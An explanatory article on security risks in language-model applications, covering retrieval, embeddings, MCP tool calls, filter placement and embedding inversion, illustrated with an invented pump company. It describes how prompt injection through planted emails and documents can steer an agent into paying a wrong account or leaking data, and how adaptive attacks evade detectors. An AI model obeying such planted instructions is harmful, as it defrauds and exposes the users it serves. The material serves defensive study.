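# Security of the data pipeline in language model systems: embeddings, retrieved documents and tool calls

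## How data moves through a language model application

The security of the data pipeline in language model systems concerns the text and data that reach or leave a language model by routes other than the chat window. A language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and produces a likely continuation. With further training to follow instructions, it can answer questions, summarise documents and write commands for other software. Companies usually build an application around the model that looks things up in company files, reads the web or a mailbox, and passes the model's commands to other programs. The user sees only a text box and an answer, but several layers of software handle the data in between. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, locate security failures in the interactions among the web page, the model that turns text into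 numbers, the database that stores those numbers, the search interface and the application's own code.

An invented pump company has an assistant that answers questions from internal files, reads staff email, and can send messages and make payments. A clerk in accounts asks it for the payment terms with a supplier, Halden Castings, and tells it to pay the invoice Halden emailed this week, if it is due, and let them know. Real products work similarly. Microsoft says that before its 365 Copilot sends a prompt to the model, it adds material from the emails, chats and documents the user has permission to open.

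### From files to stored embeddings

Much of the work happens before the clerk types anything. In the first step, ingestion, a program collects files from places the company has chosen (the contracts folder, the staff wiki, old support tickets) and extracts their text. Anyone who can save a file in one of those places can therefore put text into the pipeline. The collection may be very mixed. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) gives Wikipedia and Reddit as examples of public sources for such a knowledge base, and patient records as an example of private ones.

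A thirty-page contract is too long to make a good search result, so the program next cuts each document into chunks, passages that it can embed and retrieve separately. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length, counted in tokens, the words and fragments of words that models process. For a standard commercial set-up on Amazon's cloud, *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) used chunks of 300 tokens with a 20% overlap between neighbours. A new chunk therefore begins every 240 tokens, and a 3,000-token contract yields 13 chunks instead of the 10 it would yield without overlap. Overlap is meant to keep sentences that straddle a cut intact, but it may not help. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani (2026) varied chunking method, size and overlap with one retriever and one model, and found that overlap raised indexing costs with no measurable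 benefit. Overlap also leaves some sentences in two chunks, so a company that wants to delete one of them has to find both copies.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* uses the distance between two lists to measure how related the texts are. In the Amazon set-up, each list has 1,024 numbers. If a company rents its embedding model from a cloud provider, the full text of every chunk goes to that provider at this stage.

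The embeddings go into a vector database, which finds the embeddings closest to a query's embedding. The database usually stores each embedding with the chunk's text, or a pointer to it, and a few fields such as file name and date. This creates a second copy of the company's documents in a different place, often under different access rules. The numbers in an embedding look like noise to a person, but they are designed to encode much of the text's meaning.

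### Search and prompt assembly

When the clerk's request arrives, the application embeds it with the same model and searches for the nearest chunks. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows from a common origin:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's embedding and d is a chunk's embedding. The dot product q · d multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score ranges from −1, when the embeddings point in opposite directions, through 0, when they are at right angles, to 1, when they point in the same direction. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the score is just the dot product.

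Two numbers per embedding are enough to show the ranking. Suppose the clerk's question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the store holds three passages whose embeddings also have length 1.

| Passage | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: payment clause of the Halden contract | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
| B: Halden's delivery schedule | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |
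| C: wiki page on paying suppliers | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |

The application takes the k passages with the highest scores. With k = 2, it gets A and C but not B. The Amazon set-up used k = 5, so it could retrieve up to 1,500 tokens of stored text per question. Unless the developer adds a minimum score, a plain top-k search returns k passages even if the best match is poor. The formula doesn't account for who wrote a passage, whether it is true, or whether the clerk is allowed to read it. Permissions need a separate step, such as Copilot's restriction to what the signed-in user can already open.

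Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching the k passages most similar to a query and placing them in the model's prompt. In Arzanipour and colleagues' notation, a retriever R takes the query q and the document collection D and returns a set of k documents, D_q. The application joins these to the query to form q′ = (q, D_q), and the model G produces the answer y = G(q′). The answer therefore depends on both the query and D_q, which the user may never look at.

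In practice, the assembled prompt contains more than q and D_q. The pump company's application includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the clerk's request, and passages A and C. The model reads all of this, along with any tool results, as a single sequence of text called the context window. Developers label the parts, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), attributes many vulnerabilities in language model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a web form.

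### Tool calls and the answer

Passages A and C give the payment terms, but the invoice is in the clerk's mailbox. To get it, the assistant has to act as an agent, which is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls in a loop to complete a task. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it produces structured text that names a tool and gives the arguments. The application parses that text, runs the tool, and adds the result to the context window. The model then continues from the longer sequence and may make another call.

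Many applications connect models to tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. In the MCP specification, the application is the host, a connector inside it is the client, and a server, which may belong to a different company, provides the tools. The client first requests a list of tools, and each entry has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema for the arguments. The model uses this text and schema, together called the tool description, to determine what the tool does and how to call it. The application also puts the tool description in the context window, so whoever runs the server writes part of the prompt.

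The standard has spread quickly. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The version released that month removed sessions, in which the server and client shared a memory of earlier calls. A server that needs to track something, such as a shopping basket, can instead return an identifier, which the model copies into its next call. Some of the tracking data that the connection used to hold therefore now passes through the model's context window.

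For the clerk's request the assistant makes three calls:

1. A mailbox search for "Halden invoice". The result is the whole email, with the amount, the bank details and anything else the sender put in it.
2. A payment, with the payee, account number and amount as arguments.
3. A message to Halden, with the address and the wording as arguments.

A tool-call payload is the data a call carries, both the arguments sent and the result returned. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends keeping a person in the loop who can deny a call, but leaves the design of the interface to the developer. Suppose the pump company has switched off confirmation for payments under £5,000 because the clerks complained. The assistant pays the £4,180 invoice without asking for confirmation, then reports that terms are 30 days, the invoice was due, and the money and a note are on their way.

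Some agents search files through tool calls instead of using a vector database. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared vector retrieval with grep, a command that finds lines matching a pattern, on 116 questions about long conversation histories. Grep was generally more accurate, although scores also depended strongly on the agent software around the model. A company that works this way has no stored embeddings that could leak, but the text of its files still enters the context window as a tool result.

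### Where the two filters sit

An input filter is software that inspects the user's prompt and blocks or edits it. An output filter does the same to the model's final answer. When the clerk sends a request, the input filter checks it before the model starts work, and the output filter checks the finished answer before it reaches the clerk's screen. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, states that when several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that produces the final output.

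In the example, all of the following passes without crossing either filter:

- the text of every file and chunk, and every embedding, that entered the store beforehand
- the embedding of the clerk's question, on its way to the vector database
- passages A and C, on their way into the prompt
- the descriptions of the mail, payment and message tools
- the arguments of the three calls, including the account number
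- the results of the three calls, including the full text of Halden's email

The model wrote the message to Halden for an outside recipient, so it is the kind of text a company would want to check. But the model sent it as a tool argument, so it never reached the output filter. Developers can close part of this gap with tool guardrails, which OpenAI's kit also includes. These check arguments and results, but only for the function tools to which a developer has attached them. A filter can also miss things in the text it does inspect.

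### Security goals and attacker positions

Computer security traditionally has three goals. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, and integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. Availability means that users get timely and consistent access to the system. At the pump company, confidentiality fails if a competitor obtains the Halden contract. Integrity fails if the assistant quotes 90 days where the contract has 30, or pays the wrong account. Availability fails if the assistant stops answering questions about suppliers.

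Some researchers consider three goals too few for systems that take actions. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) add five, including "agency control", which means that the model cannot exceed the user's intent, its tools' privileges or the organisation's policy. A payment to the wrong account is a failure of both integrity and agency control.

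What an attacker can do depends mostly on where they stand. Four positions cover most of the published attacks on these channels.

| Position | Who this could be at the pump company | What it allows | Goals mainly at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the vector store | Someone at the hosting firm, or a thief with a backup | Copying embeddings and the fields stored beside them | Confidentiality |
| Writes a document | Anyone who can edit the wiki or send staff an email | Placing text that the assistant may later read | Integrity first, then the other two |
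| Queries the system | An employee, or a customer if the company lets customers in | Asking questions and studying the answers | Confidentiality |
| Supplies a tool | The operator of an MCP server, or someone who has taken it over | Writing the description, receiving arguments, returning results | All three |

Other papers make similar distinctions using different terms. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) separates an attacker who can query the system but has no control over the database from one who can write to it. Arzanipour and colleagues also distinguish attackers by prior knowledge, since one who already has part of the document collection is better placed than one who starts with none of it, even if both can only query the system. An attacker can also combine these positions. Natanzi and Tang describe an adversary who begins as an ordinary user, plants text on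 a public web page, waits for the system to retrieve it, and uses the way the agent then behaves to gain further access.

Being able to write content into the system is probably the easiest position for an attacker to reach, since it takes only an email address and no account at the company. Most of the research also covers this position. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 64 attack papers, of which 42 describe attacks that start by planting content before retrieval and 16 describe attacks that infer or extract protected content. These paper counts may reflect what is convenient to study as much as what attackers do.

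The danger also depends on what the assistant can access and do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) identified three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. He argued that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending them private data. The pump company's assistant has all three because it reads contracts, reads email from strangers, and sends messages. Even a tool that only loads an image from the web, or shows the user a link to click, can send data out in the address.

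As evidence, Willison lists 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This works when one vendor controls every part of a product, but it helps less when people combine tools from different suppliers, as MCP encourages, because no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

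His rule is about data theft, and other harms need fewer ingredients. A fraudulent payment requires only untrusted content and a tool that can act on it, not private data. If the pump company cut its assistant off from the contracts folder and every other private file, Halden's terms would be safer, but a stranger's email could still reach a model that can pay bills.

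## What filters on prompts and answers can and cannot see

A filter meant to keep a stranger's email from steering the assistant can fail in two ways. A coverage failure happens when the dangerous data never passes through the filter. A recognition failure happens when the filter checks the data but lets it through, because a harmful instruction can look like ordinary text. Adding filters in more places fixes coverage failures but does much less to prevent recognition failures.

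### How filters work

The simplest filters apply written rules. The pump company could block any answer that contains a bank account number, or any prompt that contains a phrase from a list. Rules are fast and predictable, but they match only what their author anticipated, so a paraphrase gets past them.

To build a trained classifier, developers collect texts, label each one harmful or harmless, and train a model on them to score new texts for harmfulness. The filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Many of these classifiers build on BERT, a small language model suited to classifying text.

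Llama Guard is a larger classifier that Meta made by further training its Llama language model. According to *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, it labels prompts and responses in 14 categories, such as elections, privacy and defamation. It reads only the text that the application passes to it. Its labels concern a text's subject, so an email asking for payment to a new account looks like any other email about an invoice.

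Developers can also use a second language model as a judge by giving it a policy in ordinary language and asking whether a text complies. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, can run such a check on the user's input and on the final answer. It also supports checks on retrieved passages and tool calls, but the developer has to set up each one. A judge can handle cases that nobody labelled in advance, but it requires an extra model call. The attacker's text also enters the judge's own context window. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that an attacker can therefore plant instructions for the judge as well.

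### What one commercial product reads

Microsoft sells filters, which it calls guardrails, as part of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. They can scan the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool scans are still in preview and work only for agents built in Microsoft's agent service. By default, the filters check prompts and completions. The defaults and options apply to the clerk's request from the pump company as follows.

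| Data | Default checks | What the developer can add |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's message | Hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, and attempts to override the system's rules | Different thresholds |
| Retrieved passages A and C | None for hidden instructions | A document check, if the application tags the passages |
| Arguments of the three tool calls | None | Checks at the tool-call point (preview) |
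| Results of the three tool calls | None | Checks at the tool-response point, including the document check (preview) |
| The final answer | The same four kinds of harmful content, plus protected text and code | Different thresholds |
| Stored embeddings | None | None |

In a conversation with several turns, Microsoft's standard harm checks run on the latest user message. The check for hidden instructions in retrieved documents does little unless the developer tags where each document begins and ends. An older page, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, lists this check as on by default, with the tagging as a requirement, but the newer list of defaults omits the check.

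A company can also lose coverage without noticing. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose guardrail checks for violence in its input and output but not in its tools. The agent's tool calls and the responses to them are then not scanned, even if the model's own guardrail covers them.

Scanning at more points adds delay. Microsoft estimates roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds per scan point and suggests that busy applications start with only the essential checks. If every scan takes that long, the eight scans for the clerk's request (one input, three calls, three results and one output) add 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. A clerk would hardly notice, but for an agent that makes 100 tool calls, scanning every call and result would add 10 to 20 seconds.

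Even with every option switched on, none of the filters inspects the vector database. A text classifier couldn't do much with an embedding, and a thief who copies the database sends the model no prompt and receives no answer for the filters to check.

### Why recognition is hard

Database developers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, with parameterised queries, which work without recognising malicious text. The program first sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find the supplier whose name is ___". The database parses this command, which fixes its structure, and only then fills the blank with whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor typed a command, the database searches for a supplier with that text as its name.

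Parameterised queries work because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell code from data. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands to obey from material to read. Both reach the model in the same context window, and its developers have trained it to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues compare this with earlier security flaws that mixed commands and data, and conclude that structural defences succeeded in those cases where detection had failed.

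Ordinary business text is also hard to filter because it is full of instructions. Halden's real invoice contains an instruction to pay £4,180 into a stated account. A forged invoice can use the same words with a different account number. The two invoices differ in who owns the account, which even a careful reading of the email cannot reveal.

A model can confuse data with instructions even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) built a simulated email client and told its model, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, to summarise some emails and ignore any requests inside them. One email asked its recipient to confirm receipt, and the model produced the tool call to send the confirmation. A filter strict enough to block that email would also block a lot of normal office email.

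### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues also measured how well models keep instructions and data apart. Each of their 9,160 test cases has four parts:

- a task, such as judging whether a statement is positive or negative
- some data for the task, such as a statement about a disappointing product launch
- a probe, which is a stray question such as what a group of crows is called
- a witness, a word that almost certainly appears only if the model answers the probe (here, "murder")

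They ran every case twice. In one run the probe sat among the instructions, where the model should answer it. In the other it sat in the data, where the model should treat it as more text to judge. The separation score counts only the cases in which the model answered the probe when it was an instruction:

separation = (cases with the witness in the first run but not the second) / (all cases with the witness in the first run)

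A model that never separates instructions from data scores 0%, and one that always does scores 100%. Scores for nine models ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it answered about four out of five of these stray questions in the data. Greater capability didn't raise scores. GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5, and Llama 3 lower than Llama 2.

They then tried three remedies. The averages below are for the seven open models. Utility is the share of probes that a model answered when the probes were real instructions.

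| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Better-worded prompts | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimised prompts | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Further training nearly closed the gap, but it made the models worse at following instructions. Llama 2's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. GPT-4 did much better with a well-chosen prompt alone, reaching 95.3% separation with no loss of utility, though it may have benefited from having generated much of the test set. It still answered hundreds of probes that it should have ignored.

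The nine models that produced these scores are all old. The test also put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message. Developers train chat models to answer users, so some of the low scores reflect where the test put the data. I expect a current model to score better, but a higher average would not give the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

A more structural remedy changes the model itself. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which is normally the same whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the lists for data tokens by a fixed 90 degrees, so that the model could distinguish the two roles starting at its first layer. Separation between instructions and data was 12 to 44 percentage points higher than in ordinary models with the same training. The average attack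 success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. This is real progress, but it offers far less protection than parameterised queries gave databases. It also depends on the application correctly labelling which text is data.

### Testing filters against attackers who adapt

Prompt injection means planting text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Developers often test a filter for it on a fixed collection of known attacks. This can overstate how well the filter works, because attackers can write new ones.

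Even without new attacks, a filter with a high AUC can perform poorly in use. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, on 700 clean texts and 4,900 that contained planted instructions. Its AUC was 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen contaminated text would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one 92% of the time. But a working filter also needs a threshold, and at PromptGuard's threshold it flagged every contaminated text along with 89% of the clean ones, or about 620 of the 700.

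Attention Tracker, which looks for signs that a model's attention has shifted from its task to a planted instruction, had the opposite problem. Its AUC was a perfect 1.00 on both benchmarks that Jia and colleagues used, yet it missed 69% of the contaminated texts on one of them. When they ran an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, the miss rate on that benchmark rose to 100%. On the other, it rose from zero to between 66% and 96%, depending on how much of the text the attack could change. These adaptive tests were small, with 25 and 50 cases, but every text that evaded the detector also got the model to do the attacker's task.

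Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The defences relied on special prompts, extra training, filters or secret test signals, and the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. The team attacked them using three kinds of automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. One defence, which marks text in the prompt to keep the model on the user's task, had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but it let through more than 95% once the attack could adapt.

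Four of the 12 defenses were filters. The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts had no obvious sign of malice, so stricter settings would also have flagged more innocent text. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

The test favoured the attacker. After each try, the automated search received the filter's verdict and confidence score, which a stranger emailing the pump company would not. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers generous computing resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many everyday attacks a filter stops. But some of these filters are public, so an attacker can download one and practise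 on it. The human participants often had limited feedback and still found 123 successful attacks under the strictest filter setting. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, also got past a classifier meant to catch such attacks.

Newer work has not overturned these results. Narisetty and colleagues still relied on both papers in June 2026 when they argued that filters offer no guarantee against an adaptive attacker. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) list evasion and false alarms as continuing weaknesses of detectors, and add that scanning overhead grows as an agent's context gets longer.

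### Small error rates at scale

A filter with a 1% miss rate sounds good, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts are independent, the probability that the filter stops all 100 of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The probability that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing.

Real attempts are not fully independent, since a target that resists one attack may resist similar ones. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, under adaptive attack in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. These figures are for a model rather than a filter, but they suggest that repeated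 attempts help attackers, though less than a formula that assumes independence predicts.

False alarms add up as well. Suppose the pump company has 200,000 chunks and scans them all with a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text:

0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000

If an attacker had also planted 20 chunks and the filter caught every one, only about one flag in a hundred would be a real attack. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer would need 67 hours to check them all. People who do this for long tend to start approving flagged chunks without checking them.

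Microsoft suggests handling false alarms from its document check by logging detections instead of blocking them, or by exempting trusted sources. Foundry's agents don't currently support the log-only setting. Exempting a trusted source may be sensible, but if the pump company exempts Halden's address, anyone who breaks into Halden's mailbox gets the exemption too.

### Moving filters to ingestion and tool results

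Filters are still useful. They take little compute, need no change to the model, and stop people who paste in a known attack and don't persist when it fails. Nasr and colleagues, whose results are among the worst for filters, still consider them a useful but limited part of a defence. Much of the coverage problem can also be fixed, because a filter can run wherever an application handles text.

AWS recommends filtering documents before they enter the knowledge base. A document can contain text that people can't see but a text-extraction program will still pick up, such as white letters on a white page. To remove it, AWS suggests converting each file to PDF, rendering the pages as images and reading the words back with character recognition. White-on-white text is lost because it isn't visible in the images, and macros and embedded files are removed too. For passages disguised in an encoding,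 AWS suggests a language detector, whose confidence score should be lower for a document containing strings that belong to no human language. A BERT classifier or a larger model can then check the remaining text for suspicious wording.

Ingestion is a good place for this work. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the company can run slower checks, and it can quarantine a document before the system retrieves it for a user. The company can also remove invisible text during conversion without having to judge whether the hidden words are malicious.

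Visible text is harder to filter. AWS acknowledges that attackers may choose wording that resembles normal content, and that nobody yet knows whether a model can learn to resist a wide variety of threats. A document that gives Halden's payment terms as 90 days instead of 30 contains no instruction for a filter to find. The email with this week's invoice never goes through ingestion because the assistant fetches it with a tool call.

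A filter has to check tool results as they arrive. Missing a planted instruction early can be harmful because the text stays in the context window and the model reads it again at every later step. In Wen and colleagues' tests of undefended agents on tasks with four tool calls, planted instructions succeeded 61% of the time when they first appeared in the first round and 15% when they first appeared in the second.

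Tool arguments are easier to check than free text because a payment call, for example, has named fields. A rule can compare the account number in the call with the one in the company's supplier records and hold the payment if they differ. The rule never reads the email, so it works however persuasive the email is. This kind of check is more like a reference monitor than a text filter. A reference monitor is a small component outside the model that checks every action against a policy before it runs.

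## Recovering text from stored embeddings

Embedding inversion reconstructs a text from its embedding, and in experiments it has recovered whole sentences word for word. Storing embeddings is therefore unsafe, at least for short texts. Yet *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) describes database services that receive only embeddings, claim that storing them is safe, and encourage customers to upload private data. Many companies also worry little about thieves copying their vector database, because nobody can read an embedding by looking at it.

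### Inversion as a search

Let f be the embedding model, x the original text and e = f(x) its embedding. The attacker has e and wants x. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treat this as a search for the text whose embedding is most similar to e:

x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(f(x), e)

Here x̂ is the attacker's reconstruction, and cos is the cosine similarity that the application uses for retrieval. If the score is exactly 1, the attacker can be almost certain that x̂ is the original text, because two different texts rarely share an embedding.

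An attacker cannot try every possible text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴⁴ sequences of 32 tokens. But most of those sequences are gibberish, and the attacker can use the similarity score to search the rest, since a partly correct guess usually scores higher than a wrong one.

An embedding can hold far more information than is needed to record a short text's exact wording. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so a 32-token text takes about 480 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, has 24,576 bits. The experiments show that much of the wording survives, although an embedding model is meant to capture meaning and could discard the wording.

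### vec2text

Earlier attacks had recovered little more than an unordered set of words. Morris and colleagues' method, vec2text, uses two models. The first turns the stored embedding into a rough guess at the text. The attacker embeds this guess with the same embedding model that produced the stored embedding. The second model then compares the two embeddings and rewrites the guess. The attacker repeats the last two steps to correct the text further.

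One example is a Wikipedia sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954.

| Round | Similarity to the target | Birth date in the guess | Birthplace in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen |

The third guess lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact. But the similarity was already 0.99 in the second round, when the day and the town were still wrong. A high similarity score therefore doesn't assure a thief that a reconstructed account number is correct.

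Morris and colleagues trained vec2text on 5 million Wikipedia passages and tested it on others. All the passages were cut to 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base, an open model. The attack's first guess was never exactly right, but fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the texts exactly. Keeping several candidate corrections at each round (beam search) raised this to 92.0%.

Access to the embedding model accounts for much of this success. In a separate test without beam search, the corrector recovered 52.0% of texts when it was given the embeddings of its own guesses, and 4.2% when it was not.

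The 92% figure is a best case, because the test passages were short and came from the same source as the training data. The best setting recovered 60.9% of web passages about 32 tokens long from embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, then a leading commercial model.

### What the attacker needs

vec2text needs a separately trained inverter for each embedding model. According to Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, that means 5 million queries to the embedding model and two days of training on four graphics processors (GPUs). This is not as expensive as it sounds. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, embedding 5 million passages of 70 tokens cost $35. Once trained, an inverter also works on any database that uses the same embedding model.

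Later methods need less access to the embedding model or less training. Huang and colleagues considered an attacker who cannot query the embedding model but has some leaked texts and their embeddings, perhaps from a partial breach. Their attack trains a substitute to imitate the hidden model, then trains an inverter mostly against the substitute. Zhang and colleagues' method, ZSinvert, has an ordinary language model propose wordings and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. It also needs a correction model, but the same one works for every embedding model and takes ten minutes to train.

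*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares the requirements of several attacks, including two newer ones. ALGEN learns a mapping from the victim's embeddings to those of a model for which the attacker already has an inverter. Zero2Text also learns a mapping, but during the attack and without an inverter or leaked data to learn from.

Many attacks that recover text from embeddings need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that needs neither. Vec2vec translates embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one, using only a collection of embeddings from each.

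| Method | Queries to the victim's embedding model | Leaked data, besides the embedding to invert | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text (2023) | Millions | None, if queries supply the training pairs | An inverter for each embedding model |
| Transferable inversion (2024) | None | Thousands of texts with their embeddings | A substitute model and an inverter |
| ALGEN (2025) | Yes | A small set of embeddings | A text generator and a mapping |
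| ZSinvert (2025) | Yes | None | One correction model for all embedding models |
| vec2vec (2025) | None | A collection of embeddings | A translator between embedding spaces |
| Zero2Text (2026) | Yes | None | None in advance |

Attackers who have less to work with generally recover less. ZSinvert reached a token F1 of 50 to 60 out of 100 on 32-token web passages. Token F1 combines the share of guessed words that are right with the share of original words recovered, ignoring their order. ZSinvert's output often reads like a loose paraphrase. The vec2vec paper claims to extract enough information to classify documents and infer attributes, which is much less than the full text.

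ZSinvert is also slow, at 30 to 90 seconds per embedding on one GPU. At 30 seconds each, the pump company's 200,000 chunks would take 69 days. That is an obstacle for a casual thief, but a thief with ten GPUs could finish in about a week.

### Inferring which embedding model is in use

Most of these attacks are easier, or only possible, if the attacker knows which embedding model the victim uses. Raelijohn and colleagues showed in July 2026 that an outsider can often identify the model from search results. Embedding models rank documents differently, so the attacker sends a question to the target system, runs the same question through several candidate models on the same documents, and rules out the candidates that retrieve a different set of documents.

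Researchers tested 13 open models on a collection of 7,400 web passages. When the system returned three passages per question, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically written questions were each enough to tell the models apart. With five passages, 4,547 were. An attacker who picked questions at random usually needed only a few.

The attack assumes that the documents are public, that the right model is among the candidates, and that the system shows users which passages it retrieved. The pump company's contracts are private, so they don't meet the first condition. The attack also doesn't yield any embeddings, so it only helps someone who has another way to get them. But companies shouldn't rely on the secrecy of their embedding model. Only a few models are popular, and anyone holding a stolen embedding can rule out many candidates by counting its entries.

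Setting a minimum similarity score for retrieved passages makes the inference harder. A threshold of 0.6 reduced the number of revealing questions from 1,249 to 194, and a threshold of 0.75 reduced it to 8. The 0.75 threshold didn't affect retrieval quality for one large model, but for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular small one, it cut the share of relevant passages found in the top thousand results from 97% to 39%. Hiding the retrieved passages would also help, but then users couldn't check where an answer came from.

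### Tests on commercial embedding models

The most recent measurements are from November 2026. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text against two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and against the older GTR-base for comparison. They tested each on five kinds of text, using 800 samples of each kind. Each sample was 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a short question.

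The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
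| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The OpenAI model leaked the most in every category. Its embeddings are also the longest, with 1,536 numbers compared with 1,024 for Mistral and 768 for GTR-base. But the three models differ in many other ways, so length may not be the reason.

The health-related texts are requests that people might type to a chatbot, chosen because they contain words such as "symptom" or "hospital", and none comes from a patient's record. Many follow stock patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, which may make them easier to reconstruct. The attack did worst on code, perhaps because it had trained on web passages and because one wrong bracket prevents an exact match. Elaasar and Lopes did not test these explanations.

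When the attack did not recover a text exactly, its output was often close to the original. ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, was 86 out of 100 for the OpenAI model on health-related instructions, 72 on general ones and 34 on code. On prose, all three models scored above 87 out of 100 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. Neither measure shows whether a name or a number was recovered correctly, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure that separately.

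Their results come from a single training run per model. Sampling error from the 800 texts alone gives the 47.4% figure a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, and another training run could shift it further. They also had no control in which the attack guessed without a real embedding. This hardly affects the exact matches, because a model is very unlikely to guess a 70-character question exactly, but lucky guesses and common phrases could raise the partial scores.

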